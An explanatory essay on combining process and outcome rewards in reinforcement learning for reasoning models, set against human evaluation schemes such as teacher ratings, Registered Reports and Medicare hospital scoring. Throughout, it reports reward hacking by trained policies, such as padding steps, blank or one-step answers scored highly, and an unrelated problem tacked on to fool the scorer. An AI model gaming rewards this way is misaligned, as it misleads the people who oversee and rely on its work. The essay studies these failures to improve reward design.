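Rahman and colleagues attribute the poor result to step inflation. The reward and the number of steps rose together during training. They show two solutions to a problem that asks for the number bases in which 17 divides 97. Early in training, the policy solved it in 19 steps. By training step 270 it took 39, including several that stated that 17 and 97 were numbers in base b. Both solutions gave the right answer, 70. Only the longer one mistakenly listed 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it.

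The incentive was small for such a large effect. One wrong step out of 19 lowers the reward by 0.4/19, or about 0.021, and one out of 39 lowers it by about 0.010. Doubling the length therefore adds only 0.011, while a right answer adds 0.6.

The way GRPO calculates advantages probably explains much of it. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem get a favourable verdict. Writing s for the share of steps marked correct, each attempt earns

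R = 0.6 + 0.4s

Subtracting the group average removes the 0.6, because every attempt has it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.4, because it multiplies both the differences and the spread. The advantage becomes

A = (s − average of s) / standard deviation of s

When all 16 attempts at a problem pass, or all 16 fail, only the process score distinguishes them. Reducing its weight from 0.4 to 0.04 would then make no difference, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. The official 40/60 split applies only to problems where some attempts pass and others fail, and these become rarer on easy problems as the policy improves. To keep a small process weight small, a developer must either avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation or handle groups with identical outcomes separately.

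Another design blended separate advantages for the verdict and the steps, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and divided each step's reward by the number of steps. The policy learned to put its whole solution in a single step unless Rahman and colleagues added a penalty to prevent it. The most accurate design, at 44.0 per cent, ignored a step's mark when it disagreed with the overall direction of the training signal, so it neither penalised correct steps in failed solutions nor rewarded wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, it led the policy to pad its solutions even more than the weighted sum did, because the reward model missed errors in very long ones.

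*ScalePRM* is an imperfect test of adding process and outcome scores because the same model produced both, so a policy that gamed the step scores could also game the outcome score. An outcome score protects the sum only if it is hard to game. Before the researchers imposed the format rule, policies trained on the outcome score alone learned to follow a failed solution with an unrelated problem they could solve. The reward model gave full marks for the second problem, and accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero.

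### Adding checked answers

A fairer test adds step scores to outcome scores from a program that checks the answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran this test with two process reward models in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained one on steps that people had labelled right or wrong. The other, which they call unsupervised, learned without such labels, from a language model's estimates of where the first mistake in each solution was likely to be.

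The experiment compared three policies trained on the harder problems in a mathematics collection, using checked answers alone, step scores alone, or both. The process reward was roughly the lowest step score in the solution. The combined reward added the two with equal weights, but answers were checked for only 10 per cent of the problems. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks with the unsupervised model.

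| Policy | Checked answers only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 47.2% |

Simply adding the two scores beat checked answers alone for every policy, by as much as 4 points for the smallest. But step scores alone did just as well, since the differences between the last two columns are smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain therefore seems to come from the step scores.

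Checked answers did not reliably prevent reward hacking either. The first row makes the step scores look better than they were, because Gadetsky and colleagues had to use versions of Qwen2.5-7B saved before it began to exploit them. With the unsupervised reward model, Qwen eventually learned to write one sensible step and stop. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote down the two cases and left the problem unsolved. The reward model gave this answer 0.99, and gave the other one-step answers printed in the paper between 0.94 and 0.99.

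The model trained on human labels was easier to exploit. All three policies learned to submit blank or nearly blank answers, which the model scored at about 0.65. Adding checked answers did not stop this, and the smallest policy collapsed earlier than it had with step scores alone.

The low share of checked problems may be why. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.6 for its steps and has a 70 per cent chance of being right, while a single safe step scores 0.98 and is never right. If a right answer adds 1 point on checked problems, the honest solution averages 1.3 on those and 0.6 on the rest. If the policy cannot distinguish the two kinds of problem and only 10 per cent are checked, honest work averages 0.67, which is less than the safe step's 0.98. With these invented numbers, the developer would have to check about 54 per cent of the problems before honest work scored higher.

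Gadetsky and colleagues mention that different weights or a larger share of checked answers might help, but they did not test either. Their result is evidence against relying on a little outcome reward to keep a model from exploiting a process reward, but it is not much evidence against adding the two rewards when every problem has a checked answer.

The quality of the process score made a bigger difference. The two policies specialised in mathematics finished training on unsupervised step scores without any sign of reward hacking, even without checked answers. To find out why, the researchers used the ordinary supervised method to train another process reward model on labels from the unsupervised model. A policy trained on its scores no longer handed in blank answers, but it learned to squeeze a complete solution into one long step. How a policy cheats therefore seems to depend mainly on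 the pattern of labels used to train the reward model. People who label steps rarely see a blank solution, so their labels may do little to train a reward model to give one a low score.

### When a simple sum works

The best case for simple addition comes from an experiment in which every answer was checked. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared outcome-only GRPO with a method that adds the average step score to the outcome reward. They also tested their own method, Process Relative Policy Optimization, which combines the two scores separately for each part of a solution.

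The method cuts a solution into up to six segments, at points where the policy was most uncertain what to write next. A process reward model scores each segment from 0 to 1. The training program subtracts 0.5 from each score and divides the result by 0.289, the standard deviation of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then adds the outcome reward minus the group's average, which shifts the score of every segment in the solution by the same amount.

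Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and half the attempts in a group are right. A segment that scores 0.9 has a process advantage of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.289, or 1.38. Adding the outcome score gives 2.38 in a successful solution and 0.38 in a failed one, so training still mildly reinforces a good segment that came before a mistake. A segment that scores 0.3 gets 0.31 in a successful solution and −1.69 in a failed one. These distinctions are lost with a simple average, which gives every segment in a solution the same credit.

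The next table compares the methods. The first two rows show the share of 500 problems solved at the first attempt. The other rows show the share of competition problems the larger policy solved at least once within a set number of attempts, averaged over limits from 8 to 128.

| Policy and test | Outcome only | Average step score added | PRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 61.2% | 64.0% | 64.4% |
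| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 69.8% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 38.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 31.7% | 29.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 91.0% |

On MATH, adding the average step score to the outcome reward brought most of the benefit. It helped the smaller policy solve 14 more problems than the outcome reward alone, and with PRPO the policy solved only two more than that. Using both methods together raised the smaller policy's score to 66.0 per cent, but the larger policy scored 70.6 per cent, lower than with PRPO alone. Differences of this size could easily change if someone repeated the training.

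Simple averaging looks worse on the harder competitions. Its 15-point deficit on AIME 2024 is large, but it amounts to only four or five of the test's 30 problems. Ding and colleagues suggest that noisy step scores do more harm on difficult problems. Another possibility is that rewarding approved-looking steps makes a policy's attempts more alike, so it gains less from making 128 of them. The tournament's process group may have had a similar problem, since its forecasts fell further behind when the researchers pooled them.

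Simple averaging might have succeeded here and failed in *ScalePRM* for several reasons. Ding and colleagues checked the answers with a mathematics program, so persuasive writing could not raise the outcome score. They penalised solutions longer than 1,024 tokens, which discouraged padding. They also stopped each training run early, which can hide a later collapse. Liu and colleagues list other successes for combined rewards, including systems that write computer code and database queries, where running the program provides a reliable outcome score.

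PRPO was fragile. When Ding and colleagues split solutions at random points instead of uncertain ones, accuracy on MATH fell from 64.4 per cent to 2.4. Splitting them into equal parts gave 29.8. They believe a badly placed segment mixes good and bad reasoning, so any score for it rewards or punishes the wrong thing. When they measured each step score against the other scores in the group, instead of against 0.5, the policy reached 64.0 per cent but then dropped almost to zero from the sixth pass through the data. The fixed standard was much safer, probably because comparing steps with each other always puts some below average, even when all of them are good. If the early steps in a solution fall below average, the policy learns to avoid starting long solutions. Ding and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, with an incomplete proof. They also found that training a policy on process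 advantages alone shortened its answers until they were meaningless.

### Why policies went further than teachers

In both schools and AI training, the score that was easier to raise could dominate the sum. A principal could give everyone a good observation score more easily than a teacher could raise test results, and a model could write safe steps more easily than it could solve a hard problem. Changing the weights only partly solves this. In both cases, each score's actual influence depended on how much the scores varied, so it differed from the assigned weight.

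Teachers' ratings varied too little, whereas GRPO can give small differences in reward too much weight. Principals have reasons to avoid low ratings, because they work with the people they rate and a low rating can lead to an awkward conversation, paperwork and a vacancy that is hard to fill. A small difference between two teachers' observation scores usually had no consequences, because both scores fell into the same category. GRPO divides by the spread of each group's rewards, so a difference of one hundredth of a point can become a strong incentive to write longer solutions.

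Policies also get far more chances than teachers do to discover what a scorer will accept. Gadetsky and colleagues collected eight answers to each of 64 problems in every round of training, and Qwen2.5-7B began submitting blank answers after about 30 rounds, or roughly 15,000 attempts. A teacher in Washington had about five observed lessons a year. She might have learned to include the activities on the observer's checklist, but she had no opportunity to find out by trial and error whether an empty lesson would score well. If she had tried one, the observer would have noticed, whether or not the checklist mentioned it.

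A school system that adds process scores to outcome scores therefore needs observers willing to distinguish good lessons from bad ones. An AI developer needs a process score that still works after thousands of attempts to exploit it. The developer should also read a sample of the highest-scoring solutions during training, because blank answers and 39-step solutions are easy to spot by reading but look like progress on a reward graph.

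## What happens when one test must be passed before the other counts?

With a gate, unlike a weighted sum, a high score on one measure can't make up for failing the other. Gates for people usually test procedure first, while many gates in AI training first test whether the answer is correct. The order determines which mistakes the gate prevents and who is harmed when the checker is wrong.

### Three human gates

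Most scientific journals decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, which gives researchers a reason to look for results that editors like. With a Registered Report, reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

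In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported it in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Reviewing studies before their results are known probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted them, and researchers may save the format for risky ideas. But even in the Registered Reports that were original studies, the results supported only about half of the hypotheses.

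In the same year, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues tested whether the format also produces better research. They had 353 researchers review 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria, using a scale from −4 to +4 on which positive numbers favour the Registered Report. On average, reviewers favoured Registered Reports by 0.99 for the rigour of the methods and 0.66 for overall quality. The differences for novelty (0.13) and creativity (0.22) were too small to distinguish from zero, so there was no sign that the format makes research less novel or creative. However, authors choose the format themselves, so the higher ratings may partly reflect careful researchers choosing it more often.

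In product development, a firm using a stage-gate process divides a project into stages such as concept, design and testing. After each stage, managers check the project against set criteria and decide whether it should continue. In 2008, Rajesh Sethi and Zafar Iqbal reported from a survey of new-product projects that strict enforcement of the criteria was associated with inflexible projects and a failure to learn along the way. Novel products with these problems then did worse in the market.

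A survey can't show that the strict gates caused the failures, since managers may be stricter with projects that already worry them, but the explanation is plausible. A team improving a kettle can say at the first gate who will buy it and at what price, while a team inventing a new kind of appliance may learn this only by building one. A strict gate gives the second team a reason to keep to its original plan after finding out that the plan is wrong, which is a conformity error on the scale of a whole project.

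Studies of surgical checklists have produced conflicting results. The World Health Organization's checklist requires a surgical team to pause and confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals around the world introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed.

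In 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. A 2014 paper by David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, although the margin of error includes a fall in deaths of up to a fifth.

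Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in more than nine out of ten operations, so compliance with the gate looked almost complete, but results barely changed. A team can tick the box for discussing the risks without having discussed them. In the eight-hospital study, researchers also checked whether staff took six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent, which is better evidence that staff had changed how they worked.

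A gate seems most likely to change the work when the reviewers are outsiders who gain nothing from letting a weak plan through, and when they see the plan while its authors can still improve it. Registered Reports meet both conditions. Surgical teams, by contrast, fill in their own checklists and want to get on with the operation.

Training gates meet only some of these conditions. The scorer is separate from the policy, but it evaluates an attempt only after the policy has finished. "Procedure first" therefore describes the order of the tests in the scoring rule, and the policy gets a number instead of advice on how to fix its plan. An attempt that passes on procedure also still needs the right answer, whereas a journal that has accepted a Registered Report will publish it however the results turn out.

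### Four attempts under three rules

Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a problem. A and B reach the right answer, with process scores of 0.9 and 0.3. C and D get it wrong, with process scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

One way to put the answer first is to multiply the two scores, so that a wrong answer always earns nothing:

R = R_out × R_proc

A procedure-first gate gives the outcome reward only if the process score reaches a pass mark, here 0.7. The table shows the advantage GRPO would calculate for each attempt under these two rules and under a weighted sum.

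| Attempt | R_out | R_proc | Sum, λ = 3 | Outcome × process | Procedure first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +1.40 | +1.63 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | −0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | +0.23 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −1.40 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

Under the sum, B earns 1 + 0.3λ and C earns 0.8λ, so C earns more than B once λ exceeds 2. At λ = 3, training discourages B's right answer and encourages C's wrong one.

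Multiplication prevents this. The four rewards are 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, which average 0.3. B's reward equals the average, so B has no advantage and training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the other attempts had scored higher, B would have had a negative advantage despite its right answer.

When the process test comes first, B fails it and gets the same penalty as the two wrong answers. This is desirable if B was a lucky guess, but if it was a sound solution that the process scorer rated too low, training makes a good method less likely.

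Multiplication can also give a higher average reward to a method that is wrong more often, even though a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. A single group of attempts doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose one method gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time with a process score of 0.4, and another gives it 60 per cent of the time with a process score of 0.9. Their average rewards are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

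A safer version gives full credit for a right answer and adds the process score as a bonus:

R = R_out × (1 + λR_proc)

With λ = 1, the two methods earn 1.26 and 1.14, so the more accurate one wins. The formula also limits the damage that a bad process score can do. A right answer earns at least 1 and at most 1 + λ, so a method can win on average reward only if its success rate is more than 1/(1 + λ) of the other method's, which is half when λ = 1. Plain multiplication has no such limit, because a right answer can earn almost nothing.

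### Procedure first, with exact checking

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (December 2025) tested a strict rule that the procedure must be correct before the answer counts. They trained small models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial arithmetic problems about things like the number of animals in a zoo. A program generates each problem from a graph of how its quantities depend on one another, so the correct intermediate steps are available as well as the answer. Another program marks each solution by turning the text into a graph and comparing its quantities, dependencies and values with those in the original graph.

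Zhang and colleagues first trained the models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 and tested the models on problems with 15 to 20. They compared the outcome reward alone with several weighted mixtures of outcome and process rewards, and with a gate that rewarded a right answer only if every step was correct.

Adding process verification to the reward raised first-attempt success on the longer problems by 4 to 5 per cent. Among the mixtures, weights of 0.2 for outcome and 0.8 for process gave the best balance of correct answers and consistent reasoning. Zhang and colleagues write that the strict gate improved results further, but the 4 to 5 per cent gain is for process verification in general, not the gate alone.

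That mixture has a process weight of 4, which would be dangerous with an ordinary process reward model. It gives 0.72 to a wrong answer with 90% of its steps correct and 0.52 to a right answer with 40% correct. This ranking makes sense with exact checking, since the first attempt is one mistake away from a full solution and the second probably reached its answer by luck. A policy also can't earn a perfect process score by writing one safe step and stopping, because the program checks for every quantity in the original graph.

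The gain is harder to interpret because the test used the same standard as the reward, counting an answer as a success only if every step matched the graph. A policy trained on answers alone was not rewarded for writing out every step, so part of the improvement may have come from showing the work more completely rather than solving more problems. More complete work is still valuable if the purpose is to produce reasoning that people can check.

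The result shows that counting the outcome only if the procedure passes can work when the checker makes almost no mistakes. That is much easier to achieve in a laboratory than in a hospital, a software company or a proof with several possible routes, since few real tasks come with a graph of the correct steps.

### Answer first, then quality

Developers who trust the answer checker more than the process score have good reason to make the answer the first test. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with models that answer questions about large images by repeatedly zooming in on parts of them. Such a model can zoom in on an empty patch of sky and still correctly guess what a distant sign says. An outcome reward scores that guess the same as an answer found by careful search.

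To give the models a better standard, the researchers recorded how people searched the images for 1,104 training questions, including where they moved the mouse, paused and zoomed. They turned each recording into a short written account. During training, another model compared the policy's search with the human one and scored it on five points, such as whether the views it found supported its answer. The reward was the outcome multiplied by this score.

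Across six tests, one model averaged 44.3 per cent with the gated reward and 34.0 per cent with the outcome reward. The other three models gained between 2.5 and 6.3 points. The first model's gain, the largest, was partly a recovery, because preparatory training in using the zoom tool had lowered its score from 40.1 to 31.4 per cent. The outcome reward restored only some of that loss, while the gated reward raised the score to about four points above its starting level.

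Chen and colleagues also argue that outcome rewards make searches worse. On the hardest test, outcome training raised one model's accuracy from 6.6 to 8.5 per cent, while the average quality of the searches behind its right answers fell from 72 to 66. But these percentages match 7 and 9 right answers out of 106, so a few careless searches could account for the drop.

In their most useful experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged the process score by matching each question with the record of a human search for a different question. Average accuracy fell to 28.6 per cent, compared with 34.0 per cent for the outcome reward alone and 36.4 per cent when the judge had no human record. Wrong answers still earned nothing, so the harm must have come from ranking the right answers badly. A misleading process score can therefore reduce accuracy even when an answer must first pass the outcome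 test.

The process score does not have to be very good, though. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. Their method seems to have first appeared under the name Posterior-GRPO. A program earns 1 point if it passes all its tests, plus a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning behind it. If it fails any test, the reasoning earns nothing. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, this is the safer formula with λ = 1.

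The researchers trained the reasoning scorer on pairs of explanations, one of which another model had deliberately improved or damaged. On a separate set of 219 pairs, the scorer chose the better reasoning 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even so, the policy trained with the gated reward averaged 58.5 per cent across nine coding scores, compared with 54.9 when the reward covered only tests and formatting and 50.4 before reinforcement learning. On one benchmark the policy also wrote 23 per cent less text, so it had not simply learned to pad its reasoning.

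Fan and colleagues compared this gate with two looser rules. When they added the process score, it climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while the programs stopped improving. When they multiplied it by the share of tests passed, the policy did better than with addition but worse than with the strict gate. They attribute this to reasoning scores for faulty programs being noisy and easy to exploit.

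Some good reasoning also earns no credit under the gate. Fan and colleagues found that some programs with a sound plan failed because of a small slip, such as a missing import, while some with a flawed plan passed. They accept these errors in exchange for a test that the policy can't pass just by writing persuasive reasoning.

### Why multiplying the scores may not be enough

In mathematics, simply multiplying the outcome reward by a process score has helped little. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a judge that scored each solution's reasoning 0 if it was fatally flawed, 0.5 if it had minor problems and 1 if it was fully correct. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, the model's best accuracy was 46.3 per cent with the outcome reward alone and 46.7 per cent with the two multiplied. With the process score alone, accuracy reached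 44.0 per cent, then collapsed to 2.4 per cent as the model wrote longer and longer answers that the judge scored highly.

The alternative, PAPO, calculates separate advantages for outcome and process and adds them. The outcome advantage compares all attempts at a problem, while the process advantage compares only the correct ones with one another and is zero for wrong answers. PAPO reached 51.3 per cent, five points higher than the outcome reward.

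PAPO partly addresses a problem that arises as the policy improves. Under the outcome reward, more groups contained only right answers over time, and the share of attempts with no advantage grew from about 40 per cent to 69 per cent. With PAPO, the share was about 44 per cent, because the process score could still separate good solutions from poor ones when every attempt in a group was right.

Tan and colleagues offer this as one reason for the failure of multiplication, but a different reason fits the formulas better. When every answer in a group is right, R_out is always 1, so outcome times process equals the process score, and GRPO calculates the same advantages as PAPO. The two methods differ only when some attempts fail. In those groups, the product mostly reflects the large gap between right and wrong answers, while PAPO ranks the right answers separately and gives that ranking more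 influence. Halving the weight on that ranking lowered accuracy by about three points, which is consistent with this explanation.

Like GRPO, PAPO can magnify small differences. When a group has only two right answers, PAPO gives the better one a process advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores are. The judge reduces this problem by scoring on only three levels, so answers of nearly equal quality usually tie.

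The ranking also has to be informative. When the researchers replaced the judge's scores with random ones, the policy did worse than with the outcome reward. When they rewarded length among the right answers, accuracy rose briefly to 47.0 per cent and then fell to 40.5. A more capable judge with a five-level scale raised PAPO's result from 51.3 to 54.7. These results and the mismatched search records in *HaPRL* suggest that the gate makes a process score safer to use but adds no information to it.

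### When every attempt fails

A gate can leave a policy that rarely succeeds with nothing to learn from. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts in each group. All eight fail in 66 per cent of groups. If only half of its right answers also pass a procedure test, a strict procedure-first gate raises that share to 82 per cent. An outcome-first gate leaves it at 66 per cent, because the policy would also have learned nothing from a group with no right answers under the outcome reward alone. The objection is therefore strongest against putting procedure first.

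Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing suitable tasks. Before reinforcement learning, their models could sometimes produce fully correct solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations if given enough tries, so some attempts could pass the strict gate and earn a reward. The models almost never produced such solutions to problems with 15 to 20 operations. The researchers advise developers to train on tasks that a model usually fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves when given many attempts, and to update the selection as the model improves.

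Another answer is to reward partial progress. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) first breaks problems into parts, so that attempts with the same final result can still earn different rewards. It scores the quality of right answers only later, when it returns to whole problems.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a model trained to use websites may fill in form fields forever and never press "submit" if each step earns its own reward. But an untrained model learns nothing if it earns no reward until the whole task succeeds. The guide recommends a softer gate on rewards for extras such as efficiency until the model sometimes succeeds, and a strict one after that. Even failed attempts should earn rewards for safety, correct structure, and progress that a program can confirm from the state of the website.

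This seems to conflict with the result in *ReCode*, where a softer gate did worse. But that policy could already write many working programs, so it gained little from partial credit and had many chances to exploit it. The case for a soft gate is strongest when almost every attempt fails. Partial credit should then depend on progress that a program can verify, not on a judge's opinion of the reasoning.

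*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, a method that uses a judge's process scores for wrong answers with less risk. PROGRS first calculates an ordinary outcome advantage. If the answer is right, it adds λ times the answer's process score. If the answer is wrong, it subtracts the average process score of the group's wrong answers before multiplying by λ and adding the result.

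In the four-attempt example, C and D average 0.5, so their centred scores are +0.3 and −0.3. Wrong answers as a group gain nothing from looking tidy, but C still ranks above D. The next table compares PROGRS (λ = 1) with the two successful outcome-first designs.

| Attempt | Bonus for right answers (ReCode) | Separate ranking of right answers (PAPO) | Centred scores for wrong answers (PROGRS) |
|---|---|---|---|
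| A: right, 0.9 | +1.33 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| B: right, 0.3 | +0.60 | 0 | +1.3 |
| C: wrong, 0.8 | −0.97 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| D: wrong, 0.2 | −0.97 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

Only PROGRS gives all four attempts different advantages while keeping both right answers above both wrong ones. If A and B had also failed, the other two designs would have given the policy nothing to learn from, while PROGRS would still have ranked the four attempts by process score.

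With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and eight attempts per problem, PROGRS solved 74.9 per cent of MATH-500. Outcome-only training solved 68.4 per cent with eight attempts and 69.7 per cent with sixteen. Without centring, which subtracts an average from the process scores, the same scores gave 67.8 per cent, slightly worse than outcome-only training.

The results on competition problems were mixed. On AIME 2025, PROGRS scored 10.7 per cent and outcome-only training with the same number of attempts scored 12.3, a difference of about half a problem. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored 81.5 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 77.3 for one of the outcome-only runs, but on another competition, AMC 2023, it scored 57 and the same run scored 66. PROGRS also needs a process reward model to score every step, so comparing the methods by number of attempts understates how much computation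 it uses.

Centring changes the average direction of training because it subtracts a constant only from the scores of wrong answers. Without it, every wrong answer gets a positive bonus, which makes wrong answers in general more likely. Removing that push is probably the main benefit of the method. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue instead that centring reduces noise without changing the average direction, which would be true if they subtracted the constant from the scores of all the attempts.

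A wrong answer can still earn a small bonus if its reasoning is neat. In one of their examples, the policy has to find the largest value of an expression in four positive numbers. It assumes that all four are equal, reasons neatly from there and gets 0.75, when the true maximum is about 0.81. This attempt's process score is 0.736, and the wrong attempts in the group average 0.643, so it gets a bonus of 0.093. If some attempts in the group succeed, the wrong answer's negative outcome advantage easily outweighs the bonus. If all of them fail, training makes the false assumption slightly more likely.

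### When the checker rejects a good method

A strict procedure-first gate compounds the checker's errors, because every step must pass. If a process reward model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of sound steps, a correct 20-step solution passes only 67 per cent of the time. If it wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the steps in an unfamiliar method, a correct 20-step solution using that method passes only 12 per cent of the time.

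These errors can make the policy learn the worse method. If the familiar method is right 60 per cent of the time and the unfamiliar one 90 per cent, the gate gives them average rewards of about 0.40 and 0.11. The policy will learn the familiar method, and developers who look only at the rewards will see them rise.

Process reward models are also weakest on unfamiliar methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models generalise poorly to new subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning formats. A policy that discovers a new approach during training creates this kind of change.

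Even exact checking can reject sound reasoning. Suppose a zoo has 4 lions and twice as many elephants, and the question asks for the total. The graph used by Zhang and colleagues would contain the number of elephants, 8, and the total, 12. Someone who notices that the total is three times the number of lions can write 3 × 4 = 12 and never mention 8. By their definition of process accuracy, this solution misses a step and would fail the strict gate.

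This problem remains when the outcome test comes first. *StructReward* (2026) trains models to reason about images and text, and compares the models' steps with a reference solution. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.10. A right answer earns 0.35 if none of its steps match the reference, and about 1.21 if they all match and the final result is consistent. Suppose three attempts at a problem earn 1.21, and a fourth earns 0.35 because it reaches the right answer by steps that don't match the reference. GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of −1.73, so training strongly discourages a correct and possibly original solution.

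The usual way of validating a judge, comparing its marks with people's, may not detect this bias. Tan and colleagues asked three people to mark 500 of the policy's solutions and found that the judge agreed with the majority on 94.6 per cent of the right answers. But the people and the judge all had the same reference solution, so they could agree and still share a bias against other methods.

Registered Reports deal with a similar difficulty by letting authors add unplanned analyses if they label them as exploratory. A developer could similarly set aside right answers with low process scores and have another judge, or a person, review them before they affect training. Reviewing a few dozen of these answers would show whether the gate is mostly blocking lucky guesses or methods that its designers did not think of.

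## Should the weight on process change as the agent learns?

Beginners need to be shown what to do, but a fixed procedure can stop experts from adapting to the case in front of them. This suggests giving process a large weight at first and reducing it as the learner improves. For example, a swimming teacher corrects a beginner's stroke, while a coach judges competitive swimmers mainly by their times.

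The forecasting tournament supported only half of this, since the process group fell behind over the year but had hardly any early advantage. The weights also stayed the same throughout, so the tournament could not show whether changing them would have helped.

### Medicare's hospital scores

Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, changed its weights. Under its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) withhold part of their payments to hospitals and redistribute it according to a performance score. CMS (2015) put the amount withheld for fiscal year 2016 at 1.75 per cent, or about $1.5 billion from more than 3,000 hospitals. The highest-scoring hospital gained slightly more than 3 per cent and the lowest-scoring lost the full 1.75 per cent, but about half of hospitals gained or lost no more than 0.4 per cent.

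The process part of the score measured whether hospitals gave the recommended care, and the outcome part measured results such as infections and deaths after heart attacks. The table shows how the weights changed. The figures for the first three years come from Find-A-Code, a medical billing reference service, and the rest from CMS. Manatt's *CMS Shifts Quality Measures From Process to Outcomes*, a law firm's analysis, confirms the starting weight of 70 per cent.

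| Fiscal year | Process | Rest of the score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70% | Patient experience 30% | Programme begins |
| 2014 | 45% | Patient experience 30%, outcomes 25% | Outcomes added |
| 2015 | 20% | Patient experience 30%, outcomes 30%, efficiency 20% | Efficiency added |
| 2016 | 10% | Patient experience 25%, outcomes 40%, efficiency 25% | More weight on outcomes |
| 2017 | 5% | Includes safety at 20% | Six process measures removed |
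| 2018 | None | Clinical care, patient experience, safety and efficiency, 25% each | Process category abolished |

In the general formula, the process weight λ fell from 1.8 in 2014 to 0.25 in 2016. CMS had planned to move in this direction before the programme began. Its founding rule, *Medicare Program; Hospital Inpatient Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2011), states that scores should give more weight to outcomes and patient experience over time, and that CMS wanted to rely mainly on those measures as quickly as possible.

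In 2017, CMS removed six process measures for a different reason. It called them "topped out" because nearly all hospitals scored so well that the measures barely distinguished good hospitals from poor ones. In 2018, CMS dropped two of the last three process measures and kept the third, on early elective deliveries, but reclassified it as a safety measure.

Hospitals can reach the top score on a measure without having learned the practice it tracks. Suppose a measure records whether heart attack patients get aspirin, and every hospital scores 99 per cent. The measure then has little effect on which hospitals gain money, so dropping it saves paperwork. But hospitals reached that score while money depended on it. The score alone doesn't show whether staff would keep giving aspirin without the payment, whether they recognise the patients who shouldn't have it, or whether they have just become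 better at filling in the records.

CMS changed the weights for every hospital in the same year. If it had based its schedule on learning, it would have lowered the process weight first for the hospitals that had mastered the procedures. CMS could still test for learning by auditing a sample of records after the payment stops. If care is still as good, hospitals no longer need the incentive.

Evaluations of the programme's early years were mostly discouraging. In 2016, José Figueroa and colleagues found no sign that it had reduced deaths within 30 days. In 2017, Andrew Ryan and colleagues compared participating hospitals with small rural hospitals outside the programme. They found that participating hospitals did not improve significantly more in process scores, patient experience, or deaths from heart attacks and heart failure, although their deaths from pneumonia fell more. Neither study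 can isolate the effect of the changing weights, because all participating hospitals had the same weights at the same time.

Reducing the weight on process also doesn't guarantee that the weight shifts to patients' health. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that some hospitals with fairly low quality scores received bonuses because they scored highly on efficiency. When a hospital lacked one of the quality scores, CMS increased the weights on its remaining scores, including efficiency.

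### Guidelines or results in Indian maternity care

A trial in Karnataka, India, gives better evidence about skill, because the researchers assigned contracts at random. Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, studied 135 private maternity-care providers in rural areas between 2012 and 2014. They paid 38 for following guidelines (an input contract) and 53 for their patients' health (an output contract). The other 44 received the same guidelines but no performance pay.

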